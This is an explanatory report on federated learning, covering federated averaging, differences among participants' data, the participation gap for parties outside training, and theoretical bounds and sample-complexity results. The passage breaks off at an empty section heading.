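# Training and validating machine learning models with many parties: effects on generalisation and robustness

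## What does it mean for several parties to train and check one model?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model while each keeps its own data. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinarily, a developer gathers all the examples in one place. In federated learning, the examples stay where they are, such as on a phone or in a hospital's archive, and a central server receives only the parameters that each party's training has changed. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues widened it to cover whole organisations in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). The literature calls the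 parties clients. In this report, "participant" means either a client or a party that only tests the model.

Parties usually work this way for reasons of privacy, law and commercial secrecy. People often also claim that a model built by many parties works better in places its training data didn't cover, and is more robust to bad data and hostile contributors. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the model is compared with.

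### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg). If three hospitals, A, B and C, have 600, 300 and 100 labelled scans, a round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains on its own scans for a few passes, repeatedly nudging the parameters in whatever direction reduces its own error.
3. Each hospital returns its new parameters and keeps its scans.
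4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each hospital by its number of examples, and the next round starts from the result.

In symbols, with $n_k$ examples at participant $k$, $n$ examples in all, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the parameters that participant $k$ sends back in round $t$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2, and the values that would best fit the three hospitals' scans are 3, 1 and 6. If local training moves the parameter halfway to each hospital's best value, the hospitals return 2.5, 1.5 and 4, and the server computes 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.35. The next round gives 2.525, and later rounds approach 2.7.

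The joint value is close to hospital A's best value and far from hospital C's. If 6 really is the best value for C's patients, C has helped to build a model that suits it badly. If C got 6 by chance because it had only 100 scans, the joint value may serve its future patients better than 6 would. Much of the dispute over joint training is about how to tell these two situations apart.

A real network has thousands or millions of parameters, and the server averages each one the same way. However, averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss (a measure of error) on the full training set than either network alone. The server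 therefore starts every round by sending all participants the same model. Making several local passes per round also reduces communication, which is limited on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a method that averages after every step.

### Training, testing and judging

Besides contributing updates, a party can test a candidate model. In the workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers train several versions, then send the promising ones to participants held out of training, who measure performance on their local data. These tests affect which version the engineers accept but don't change its parameters. It matters a lot who does the testing. A hospital that helped train the model can test it on its own new patients, but measuring how the model performs somewhere new requires a hospital that was held out of training.

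A party may also judge the other parties' contributions, by voting on whether the server should accept an update or by setting how much the update counts. Either method replaces the weight $n_k/n$ in the formula with something other than a party's share of the examples. A party can take on all of these roles or just one. For example, a clinic with fifty labelled scans has too few to train on, but it may have enough to check the model for gross failures.

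### Who trains this way

Joint training was first used on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google uses its system for several features, including next-word and emoji suggestions in Gboard, its Android keyboard. Hospitals have jointly trained models on medical images, and banks have done the same on payment fraud. Less information is available about drug companies. *How federated learning is transforming drug discovery*, a Scientific Computing World article promoting a white paper made with a software vendor, describes a structural biology network of nine large pharmaceutical companies. It also describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab, through which small biotechnology firms use Lilly's models and can improve them with their own data. The article gives no accuracy figures.

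Training large language models across several parties is still mostly at the research stage. In 2024 the practical systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's newest keyboard system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. That system also stretches the definition of federated learning, because the data leave the phone. Phones now upload encrypted examples to isolated server hardware, which can decrypt them only for programs that Google has published in advance. Google still calls the system federated, arguing that the phone controls what anyone may compute from the data.

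Federations of organisations and federations of phones differ enough that results from one may not carry over to the other. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of organisations at 2 to 100 and the number of devices at up to ten billion, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations, which is still far fewer than the number of devices. A hospital takes part in every round under its own name, while a phone will probably take part once, anonymously. In any given round, 5% or more of the phones drop out.

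When three hospitals train a model together, one faulty hospital can carry a third of the weight or more. One faulty phone among thousands has little effect, unless somebody controls many phones at once. Testing the model on parties left out of training is also easier with phones, because a consortium of three hospitals that holds one back loses a third of its training sources.

### How the data differ

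A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital with its particular scanners and patients, a camera site, or a drawing style. A participant often corresponds to one domain, but a large hospital with two makes of scanner may span two, and a thousand phones in one city may all belong to the same domain.

Heterogeneity is the degree to which the participants' data distributions differ. Let $P_k(x, y)$ be the probability that participant $k$ meets input $x$ with label $y$. The frequency of labels, $P_k(y)$, can differ; for example, a cancer centre has more tumours in its archive than a general hospital. The frequency of inputs, $P_k(x)$, can differ while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when people write the same word with thicker or thinner strokes. The relation between them, $P_k(y \mid x)$, can also differ, so that two participants attach different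 labels to the same input. Avent and colleagues add differences in the quantity of data, and expect real datasets to mix all of these.

Differences in the relation between inputs and labels are harder to handle than differences in the inputs alone. If only the inputs differ, the same rule is correct for every party, and one model can in principle learn it. But if the same scan counts as "diseased" at one hospital and "healthy" at another, no model that looks only at the scan can match both hospitals' labels, however much data they provide.

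It can be hard to tell whether parties differ in their data or in how they label it. Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal*, had eight dentists label X-rays according to whether the root of a wisdom tooth overlaps the canal that carries the jaw's nerve, and treated each dentist as a participant. Four of the dentists labelled images from the same public dataset. Three of them marked an overlap in 36% to 41% of cases, and the fourth in 12%. The fourth may have received images with fewer overlaps or applied a stricter standard. The eight agreed well on a shared sample of 50 images, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. A server that receives only model parameters cannot directly check which explanation is correct.

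All of this concerns differences among the participants. The difference between the participants and the places where people later use the model is a separate matter. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means good performance on data from a distribution that was not in training, and domain generalisation means training on several domains in order to achieve it on a new one. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, state the goal as choosing parameters $\theta$ to minimise either the average or the worst loss over a set of test domains:

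$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{d \in D_{\text{test}}} L(\theta; p_d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\theta} \max_{d \in D_{\text{test}}} L(\theta; p_d)$$

Here $p_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$ and $L$ is the expected loss on it. Nobody has data from $D_{\text{test}}$ during training. Bai and colleagues give the example of a hospital network that trains a model on images from its members' various machines and then admits a new member. The newcomer may resemble one of the founding members even if they differ greatly from one another, or be unlike any of them even if they are nearly identical. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls the differences among participants cross-client shift and the difference between participants and outsiders out-client shift. The participation gap is how much higher the expected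 loss is for outsiders than for participants.

### Robust to what?

"Robust" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean that a model keeps working when the domain changes, which is also called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

It can also mean that training still works when contributions are missing or corrupted by accident. Phones lose their connection, a software bug inverts the pixels of every image at one site, or tired annotators mislabel data. Daly and colleagues report that in a 38-day run of Google's older system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point and 8.5 million contributed. Another 6.5 million received work at least once but never finished it. The missing phones were not a random sample, because phones that were available more often, or when few others were, had a better chance of selection. Missing contributions can therefore bias the training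 data as well as reduce it.

Finally, robustness can mean resistance to deliberate manipulation. An attacker who wants to ruin the model may poison their own training data or send the server arbitrary updates. A participant that might send anything, through fault or malice, is called Byzantine. An attacker may instead want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. Avent and colleagues discuss an example in which the model labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. One family of defences, robust aggregation, replaces the plain average of updates with a rule that limits the influence of extreme ones.

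Evidence that a system is robust to one kind of failure is often weak evidence that it is robust to another. Defences built for the worst case tend to cover accidents too, but a system that handles dropped connections well may have no protection against a backdoor. An ordinary accuracy test will show that a model has been ruined, but it can easily miss a backdoor.

### Better than what, and on whose data?

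Two other models give the joint one its meaning. The local-only model is what a participant gets by training alone on its own data. The pooled model is what a developer would get by putting everyone's data together and training centrally. With $A$ for accuracy, or any score where higher is better:

$$\text{benefit of participation} = A_{\text{federated}} - A_{\text{local-only}}$$

$$\text{cost of keeping data apart} = A_{\text{pooled}} - A_{\text{federated}}$$

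The dental study shows all three. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The dentists' separate models averaged 0.672, the federated model reached 0.757 and the pooled model reached 0.831. Participating therefore raised the AUC by 0.085 on average, while keeping the data apart lowered it by 0.074 compared with pooling. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could make the same federated model look like a success or a disappointment.

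*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) combines the two comparisons into the share of the distance from local-only to pooled that a method covers. For an error $r$, where lower is better, the share covered by method $m$ is

$$\frac{r_{\text{local-only}} - r_m}{r_{\text{local-only}} - r_{\text{pooled}}} \times 100\%$$

Four participants with engines drawn at random from one dataset had an average error of 15.02 when they trained alone, 14.16 with FedAvg and 14.02 when they pooled their data. FedAvg therefore achieved 86% of the improvement from pooling, compared with 53% for the dentists. This is probably partly because the participants' engine data were statistically alike and the dentists' data were not, though the two tasks also differ in most other ways.

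The pooled model's performance is usually close to an upper limit on the federated model's performance. On most of the medical datasets in *Med-MMFL* (2026), the two came within 1 to 1.5% of each other, though the pooled model won by nearly 7% on one collection of chest X-rays and the federated model won in some cases. *FedIncome* (2026), a study of income estimates for lenders with 50 state-level participants, found that which model did better depended on how much data a participant had. Participants with fewer than about 4,800 records tended to do as well or better with a variant of FedAvg, while larger ones did better with the pooled model. The federated model beat local-only training in every size group, with the largest gains among participants with little data. Where law or competition rules out pooling, participants should decide whether to join by comparing the federated model with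 local-only training.

Averaging results across participants can hide which ones have the most to gain from training together. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) divides engine records among ten participants. On one dataset, the worst model trained on a single participant's data was off by 36.5 operating cycles, while the federated model was off by 17.7.

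The choice of test data can reverse a result. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from the motion sensors of fifteen people. Each person's local-only model beat the pooled model on that person's held-out recordings. The researchers then deleted one of the eight activities from each person's data and retrained, and every local-only model scored zero when tested on the deleted activity.

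So "federated learning generalises better" could mean that the joint model predicts better than a hospital's own model, either for that hospital's patients or for the other members' patients. It could also mean that the joint model matches a pooled model on all members' patients, or that it works better at a hospital that had no part in training. A study can establish any one of these without establishing the others. Rubak and colleagues drew their test images from the same eight collections as their training images, and Peretti and colleagues tested on the same fifteen people they trained on, so neither result shows how well the model would work for another dentist or another person.

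## Why should more participants help on data from parties the model has never seen?

The argument for more participants comes from sampling. A poll of one town gives a poor estimate of a country's opinion, even with thousands of respondents, because neighbours tend to think alike. Spreading the same number of interviews over many towns gives a better estimate, including for towns the pollsters never visited. If scans from the same hospital are similarly alike, a model trained on scans from many hospitals should work better at a new hospital than a model trained on the same number of scans from one. The benefit depends on how much hospitals differ, and the argument depends on the new hospital belonging to the same population of hospitals as those used in training.

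### Two levels of sampling

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, made this argument precise. They assume a population $\mathcal{P}$ of possible participants, each with its own data distribution $D_c$. Data then arise in two steps: chance picks a participant $c$ from the population, and then picks examples $z$ from $D_c$. If $f(w; z)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on example $z$, and every participant counts equally, the aim is to make this quantity small:

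$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_c}\,[\,f(w; z)\,]$$

$F$ is the expected loss on a new example from a new participant. Nobody can compute it, because training reaches only $K$ participants with a limited number of examples each. Training lowers the average loss on those examples, $F_{\text{train}}$. Between the two lies the expected loss on new examples from the same $K$ participants:

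$$F_{\text{own}}(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_k}\,[\,f(w; z)\,]$$

The out-of-sample gap is $F_{\text{own}} - F_{\text{train}}$. For a group of hospitals, it is how much higher the model's loss is on the members' next patients than on the scans it trained on. The participation gap, $F - F_{\text{own}}$, is the further increase in loss on parties outside the group. If all parties have the same data distribution, the participation gap is zero for every model.

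Measuring both gaps requires a three-way split. Suppose 100 people have each written 100 digits. A researcher sets aside 20 writers, trains on 80 digits from each of the other 80, and keeps those writers' remaining 20 digits each for testing. This gives 6,400 training images, 1,600 test images from participants and 2,000 test images from the 20 writers set aside. Earlier studies usually held back either some of the participants or some of each participant's examples. The first method can't separate the effect of new examples from the effect of new people, and the second doesn't test on new people at all.

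### A worked example

A very simple model makes it possible to calculate both gaps exactly. Suppose each participant's data are numbers scattered around that participant's own mean, and the joint model is a single number $W$, the average of all the data. The participants' means vary around a population mean $\mu$ with variance $T$. Each participant has $n$ points, which vary around its mean with variance $S$. Point $j$ of participant $k$ is then $\mu + a_k + e_{kj}$, where $a_k$ is the participant's deviation and $e_{kj}$ is noise, so

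$$W = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k + \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,j} e_{kj}$$

A newcomer has its own deviation $a_0$ and mean $\mu + a_0$. The difference between $W$ and that mean contains three independent parts: the newcomer's deviation, the average deviation of the participants and the average noise. Their variances add up, so the expected squared error is

$$T + \frac{T}{K} + \frac{S}{Kn} = T\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{S}{Kn}$$

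For a party that took part, the calculation changes because its own deviation is already inside $W$, with weight $1/K$. Subtracting its mean leaves $-(1 - 1/K)$ of its own deviation and $1/K$ of each of the $K-1$ others. The variance from deviations is therefore

$$T\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2 + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\right] = T\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

and the expected squared error is $T(1 - 1/K) + S/(Kn)$. The participation gap is the difference between the two errors, $2T/K$. Measuring errors on individual points instead of means leaves this gap unchanged, and it also gives the out-of-sample gap, which is $2S/(Kn)$. In this example, then, the participation gap depends on the number of participants and the out-of-sample gap on the total number of points.

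The table divides 500 points among different numbers of participants, with $T = 1$ and $S = 100$.

| Participants | Points each | Error on a newcomer's mean | Error on a participant's own mean | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.04 |

The newcomer's error falls from 2.2 to 1.22 although nobody has collected any more data. Most of the improvement comes early: five participants already achieve 0.8 of the total reduction of 0.98. The participation gap also falls, but half of that fall comes from participants doing worse on their own data. A small gap is therefore not good news in itself. (Whether a participant would do better alone depends on how much data it has, since a local-only average has an error of $S/n$. That is 10 for a party with 10 points and 1 for a party with 100.)

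Even with unlimited participants and unlimited data, the newcomer's error stays at $T = 1$. The server would then have the exact population mean, but it couldn't determine whether this newcomer lies above or below it. Reducing the error further would require some information about the newcomer.

Yuan and colleagues suggest using the participation gap to persuade parties to join, since it measures what a party would gain by contributing data instead of just receiving the model. In this example, that gain is 2 with one participant and 0.04 with fifty. Outsiders have less incentive to contribute to a large federation because they already get a better model from it.

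Survey statisticians have worked with the same arithmetic for decades. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, trace it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, which introduced the idea of an effective sample size. This is the number of independent draws from the whole population that would estimate its mean equally well. Here it is

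$$\frac{Kn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{T}{T+S}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all variation that lies between participants. The 500 points are worth about 84 independent ones if they come from one participant, 250 if they come from five and 460 if they come from fifty. However much data a single participant collects, it is never worth more than 101 independent points, even though participants account for only about 1% of the variation.

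FedAvg's weights can reduce the benefit. With a weight $w_k$ for each participant, the term $T/K$ becomes $T \sum_k w_k^2$, which is smallest when the weights are equal. The three hospitals in the earlier example, with 1,000 scans in all, had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The squares of these weights sum to 0.46, compared with 0.33 for equal weights, so the hospitals provide as much variety as 2.2 equally weighted ones. With the same $T$ and $S$ as above, a newcomer's error is 1.56 under FedAvg's weights and 1.50 under equal weights, even though equal weights give more influence to the small hospital's noise. If the hospitals differed less, FedAvg's weights would give the lower error.

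### What experiments have found

Yuan and colleagues measured both gaps on six tasks. Two use EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is a participant, with either the ten digits alone or 62 digits and letters. Two use CIFAR, a set of small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. The last two are predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays and the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The figures are the percentages of the federated model's predictions that were correct.

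| Task | Participants' training data | Participants' new data | Non-participants | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, all characters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 |

The model did slightly worse on non-participants in every task. On five of the six tasks, its accuracy dropped far more between the training data and new data from the same participants. On CIFAR-100, that drop was 42.6 points, compared with a further 3 points on data from non-participants. Most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 was therefore due to ordinary overfitting, which more data could reduce regardless of who supplied it.

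Federated training itself doesn't cause the gap between participants and non-participants. When Yuan and colleagues trained on pooled data, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 59.7% for participants and 55.4% for non-participants, a slightly larger gap than under federated training. For non-participants, the pooled model was also better than the federated one on five tasks and equal on the digits. In these experiments, the benefit to non-participants comes from the variety of the data, and federated learning matters because it can reach data that nobody could pool.

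Average accuracy can hide poor results for the worst-served newcomers. On the digits, the participant at the 5th percentile had perfect accuracy, while the corresponding non-participant had 91.7%. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy for non-participants generally had a longer tail at the low end. On CIFAR-100, however, the two groups differed by only half a point at the 5th percentile and by 4.4 points at the 75th. That task had only 20 non-participants, so a few unusual ones could change these figures noticeably.

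When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of participants, accuracy for non-participants rose steadily and the gap tended to shrink, as the worked example predicts. But each new participant also brought new data, so this result doesn't separate variety from quantity. They therefore ran another test on the digits with the total amount of data fixed. The split ranged from 5% of the writers contributing 128 examples each to 80% contributing 8 each. The more writers contributed to the total, the better the model did on non-participants. This is the most direct evidence that variety itself helps, although it comes from one easy task and Yuan and colleagues show it only as a graph.

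The model also did better on new digits from the participating writers. In the worked example, by contrast, spreading the data more widely raises the error on participants' own means. This is probably because the right answer there differs between participants, while the model must give them all the same number. Writers disagree far less about the right answer, since a 7 has the same label whoever wrote it, and the network's prediction can depend on the handwriting. When only the inputs differ, data from more writers can help everyone, and the error that remains however many participants there are may be small. If parties label the same input differently, the worked example is probably the better guide.

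### Why the way of splitting the data matters

Researchers often have no data from real participants, so they split an ordinary dataset among artificial participants. The usual method gives each one a different mix of labels, so one gets mostly cats and another mostly lorries. Yuan and colleagues found that this can hide the participation gap almost completely. On the digits, the gap nearly vanished even though a label-based split made participants' label mixes differ more than those of real writers.

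This is because each participant's 7s are a random sample of everyone's 7s, so a newcomer's 7s look like those in the training data and only the mix of digits differs. With real writers, all of a newcomer's 7s are in one person's handwriting, which the model has never seen. In the formula, the gap depends on how fast the average of the participants' distributions approaches the population's distribution as more participants join. Yuan and colleagues argue that this happens quickly when each participant's data cover the full range of images for a label, and slowly when each participant's data cover a narrow range.

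Yuan and colleagues proposed a different way to build artificial participants. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and an algorithm groups similar images within each label. Another step then matches groups across labels, so that a participant gets, for instance, 3s and 7s in a similar style. On CIFAR, this split produced a participation gap, whereas the label-based split had produced hardly any. The two largest gaps in the table come from artificial participants, while the gap was between 0.3 and 0.9 points for the four tasks with real writers, speakers and forum users.

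### Later measurements

These results come from 2021 experiments on small networks, with about a million parameters for the handwriting tasks. Later studies also find that models do worse on parties that didn't take part in training, but the size of the gap varies a lot between studies. *Advocating for the Silent* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divided each dataset among 100 parties and let 40 of them train. With all 40 contributing in every round, accuracy on EMNIST digits was 98.7% on the participants' own test data and 80.1% on a test set representing all 100 parties. The corresponding figures were 61.4% and 41.6% for CIFAR-10, and 53.7% and 43.2% for Shakespeare.

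Those differences of 10 to 20 points are many times larger than the ones Yuan and colleagues found on the same datasets. They aren't participation gaps in the strict sense, because the wider test set also represents the 40 parties that trained. Wu and colleagues split the image data by label with strong skews, so the differences there may be partly due to some classes being scarce among the 40 participants. A label-based split can evidently produce a large drop when there are few participants and their label mixes are extreme. Such a split can't explain the Shakespeare result, because each participant there was a speaking role. The size of the drop on outsiders' data seems to depend heavily on how a study selects participants and builds its test sets, so a figure from one study is a poor predictor of the drop in another.

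The same experiments give better evidence about which participants help. Wu and colleagues had the server choose some of the 40 participants in each round. When it chose those whose updates were least like the others', accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set for all parties was 42.0%. Random choice gave 38.9%, and choosing the participants with the most similar updates gave 32.2%. On Shakespeare, the figures were 43.5%, 37.3% and 22.2%. Choosing dissimilar participants did about as well as using all 40 in every round, which suggests that many of the remaining updates were redundant.

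Weighting also affected accuracy, which was 53.1% on the wider EMNIST test set when parties were weighted by quantity of data, as in FedAvg, and 70.7% when they were weighted equally. The higher accuracy with equal weights is consistent with the calculation for the three hospitals, but the standard deviations were 12 and 13 points, and the advantage on CIFAR-10 was less than 2 points.

*pMixFed* (2025), which presents a method for giving each participant a partly separate model, also reports tests on parties that never took part in training. Accuracy on their data was lower when only 10% of parties participated and improved as more did. These results and the experiments of Yuan and colleagues make it fairly certain that more participants help, but how much each further participant adds is much less certain.

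### What newer bounds add

The worked example gives exact gaps for a model that is a single average. For neural networks, theorists can only derive bounds, which are upper limits on the gaps. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) derives bounds from how much a finished model reveals about which parties trained it.

Their construction starts with $K$ pairs of possible participants, and a coin toss decides which one of each pair trains. Each possible participant has $n$ pairs of examples, and further coin tosses decide which example of each pair is for training and which is for testing. An observer who has all the examples and the finished model then tries to work out how the coins fell. If the observer can do no better than chance at identifying which party of a pair took part, the model cannot systematically do better for participants than for non-participants.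 Otherwise, the model may have adapted to the participants in ways that don't carry over to others.

Conditional mutual information measures those clues. It is the amount by which seeing the model reduces an observer's uncertainty about the coin tosses, given everything else the observer knows. Let $I_{\text{part}}$ be the total information about which parties trained and $I_{\text{data}}$ the total information about which of their examples did. For a loss between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that

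$$|\text{out-of-sample gap} + \text{participation gap}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2 I_{\text{part}}}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2 I_{\text{data}}}{Kn}}$$

in expectation. With 50 participants and $I_{\text{part}} = 1$, the part of the bound that concerns participation is $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2$. If the parties all have the same distribution, that part drops out, as it should.

More participants tighten the bound only if the information grows more slowly than their number. Each coin toss can add at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to $I_{\text{part}}$, which can therefore reach $0.69K$. If the model revealed every participant's identity, the bound would be $\sqrt{2 \ln 2} \approx 1.18$ however many took part, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues treat the information terms as constant when they state how fast their bounds shrink, though they expect the actual decline to be faster.

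Where the training error is close to zero, their bound shrinks like $1/K + 1/(Kn)$, as in the worked example. They also prove a faster rate for a single round of model averaging under a class of losses that includes squared error. However, that proof requires the model to have the same dimensions as a data point, so it fits averaging numbers but not training an image classifier.

Their results also connect privacy with generalisation. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one example barely changes the probability of any output. A model trained under a strong guarantee reveals little about who contributed, so its gaps must be small. It may still be a bad model. For example, a model that ignores its training data is perfectly private and has no expected gap, because it is equally poor for everyone.

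Wang and colleagues tested estimated versions of the bounds by running FedAvg on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured gap, which is unusual for bounds on neural networks. But the researchers sorted the images by label and gave each participant two blocks of 300, so every participant's images of a given class came from the same source. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about newcomers whose images look different.

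Filatrella and colleagues extend the analysis to participants that come in groups, such as hospitals within regions. Their bound measures how far the distribution of trained models moves when one region, hospital or scan is replaced at random. It implies Wang and colleagues' bound for losses between 0 and 1. For a model that averages numbers, they also calculate the exact error, to which each level of grouping contributes its variance divided by the number of units at that level.

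Covering more regions can help more than adding participants from the same region. Suppose there are still 500 points and a total variance of 1 between hospitals, but half of that variance lies between regions and half between hospitals in the same region. For a newcomer in a new region, fifty hospitals in a single region give an error of 1 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.2 = 1.71, while five hospitals in five different regions give 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.4.

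### How many examples does it take to satisfy everyone?

Other theorists assume a fixed set of participants and work out how many examples they need in total for a model to work for all of them. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) compares this total with what one party would need alone and calls the ratio the overhead. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for calculating how many examples make a low error very likely.) If $k$ parties share no information, the overhead is about $k$. Blum and colleagues reduce it to the order of $\ln k$ when each party may receive a different classifier, and to the order of $(\ln k)^2$ when all must use the same one. They prove that it cannot in general be lower than the order of $\ln k$.

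A simple procedure explains where the logarithm comes from. Suppose some classifier suits every party, and each party wants an error of at most 4%. Each round trains a classifier on an equal mix of the remaining parties' data until the average error is at most 2%. At most half of those parties can then have an error above 4%, because otherwise the average would be higher than 2%. The round ends by testing the classifier on each party's data and giving it to every party for which it is good enough. The rest go on to the next round. With fifty parties, at most 25 remain after the first round, then 12, 6, 3, 1 and none. That takes six rounds of training instead of fifty, plus the examples used for testing.

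*Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) brought the overhead for a single shared classifier down to the order of $\ln k$ as well, including where no classifier is nearly perfect for every party. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao generalised the problem in 2022 under the name multi-distribution learning. The aim there is a model $h$ whose worst error over the $k$ distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any single model in the class could achieve:

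$$\max_{i \le k} \text{err}_{D_i}(h) \le \text{OPT} + \varepsilon$$

The number of examples needed depends on $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how rich the class of possible classifiers is. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) posed as an open problem whether on the order of $(d \ln k + k \ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Later that year, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) gave an algorithm that needs roughly $(d + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

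Joint training needs fewer examples because $d$ and $k$ are added rather than multiplied. With $d = 1{,}000$, 50 parties and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, separate training takes 50 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 5 million examples. Joint training takes 1,050 / 0.01 = 105,000, or 2,100 per party instead of 100,000. The parties share the examples needed to find a good classifier, and each adds only the smaller number needed to check that it works on its own data.

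These reductions in the number of examples depend on conditions that ordinary federated learning often doesn't meet. The algorithms choose which distribution to sample next as they learn, so they can request more examples from the parties they are serving badly. A hospital with 100 scans of a rare disease can't supply another 1,000 on request. The algorithms that need the fewest examples may also return a random choice among several classifiers, and requiring one fixed classifier from the original class can take far more examples. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives a way to produce a fixed classifier, but it assumes that all parties have the same relation between inputs and labels.

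More importantly for new parties, the guarantee covers only the $k$ distributions that the algorithm sampled and mixtures of them. If 70% of a new hospital's patients are like hospital A's and 30% are like hospital B's, the model's error there is the same weighted average of its errors at A and B, so it can't exceed the worse of the two. Multi-distribution learning gives no guarantee for a hospital with a kind of patient or scanner that no participant has.

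### Newcomers from a different population

The two-level model has a similar limit. Yuan and colleagues point out that, under their assumption, as more parties join, the training data come to resemble the data the model will be used on. Researchers who study out-of-distribution generalisation usually assume that this never happens, because the new domain contributes nothing to training.

In the worked example, suppose a newcomer comes from a second population with the same spread but a mean 3 units away from the first population's. Its expected squared error is 3² = 9 higher than that of a newcomer from the first population. Increasing the number of participants from five to fifty, with 500 points in all, lowers the error for a newcomer from the first population from 1.4 to 1.22, or 13%. For the newcomer from the second population, the error falls from 10.4 to 10.22, or less than 2%. More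 participants from the first population make the estimate of that population's mean more precise, but they don't reduce the 3-unit gap between the two means.

A richer model may do better than this, for instance if the participants vary enough that training favours features that also work elsewhere. But this depends on the features and the training method, and it doesn't follow from the sampling argument.

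Participants can also differ from ordinary newcomers because of how they came to take part. The calculation treats them as a random draw, but a medical consortium may attract mainly large teaching hospitals, and Google's training runs favour phones that are often available. If the participants' average differs from the population's by $b$, the newcomer's error rises by $b^2$, and recruiting more parties in the same way doesn't reduce that increase. With $b = 0.5$, half a standard deviation of the participants' means, fifty participants give an error of 1.22 + 0.25 = 1.47, which is higher than the 1.4 from five participants chosen at random.

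Holding some participants out of training doesn't reveal this problem, because the held-out parties were recruited the same way. A small federation can also barely estimate how much parties differ. If the hospitals' means follow a normal distribution and each hospital knows its own mean precisely, a 95% confidence interval for $T$ based on fifty hospitals runs from 0.7 to about 1.6 times the estimate. With three hospitals, it runs from about a quarter of the estimate to forty times the estimate. If the model then fails at a fourth hospital, the consortium has little basis for deciding whether that hospital is an unlucky draw from the same population or belongs to a different one.

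## What does averaging separately trained models add to having more data?

A joint model draws on data that no single participant has. Averaging separately trained models might add a further benefit, or it might lose some of the benefit of the extra data. Comparing a federated model with a local-only one can't show which, because the two differ in both data and training method. A cleaner test keeps the data fixed and changes only the method. By that test, averaging did more harm than good in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where the model trained on pooled data usually did better for non-participants. In other settings, averaging helps even when it brings in no new data.

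### Averaging when everyone has the same data

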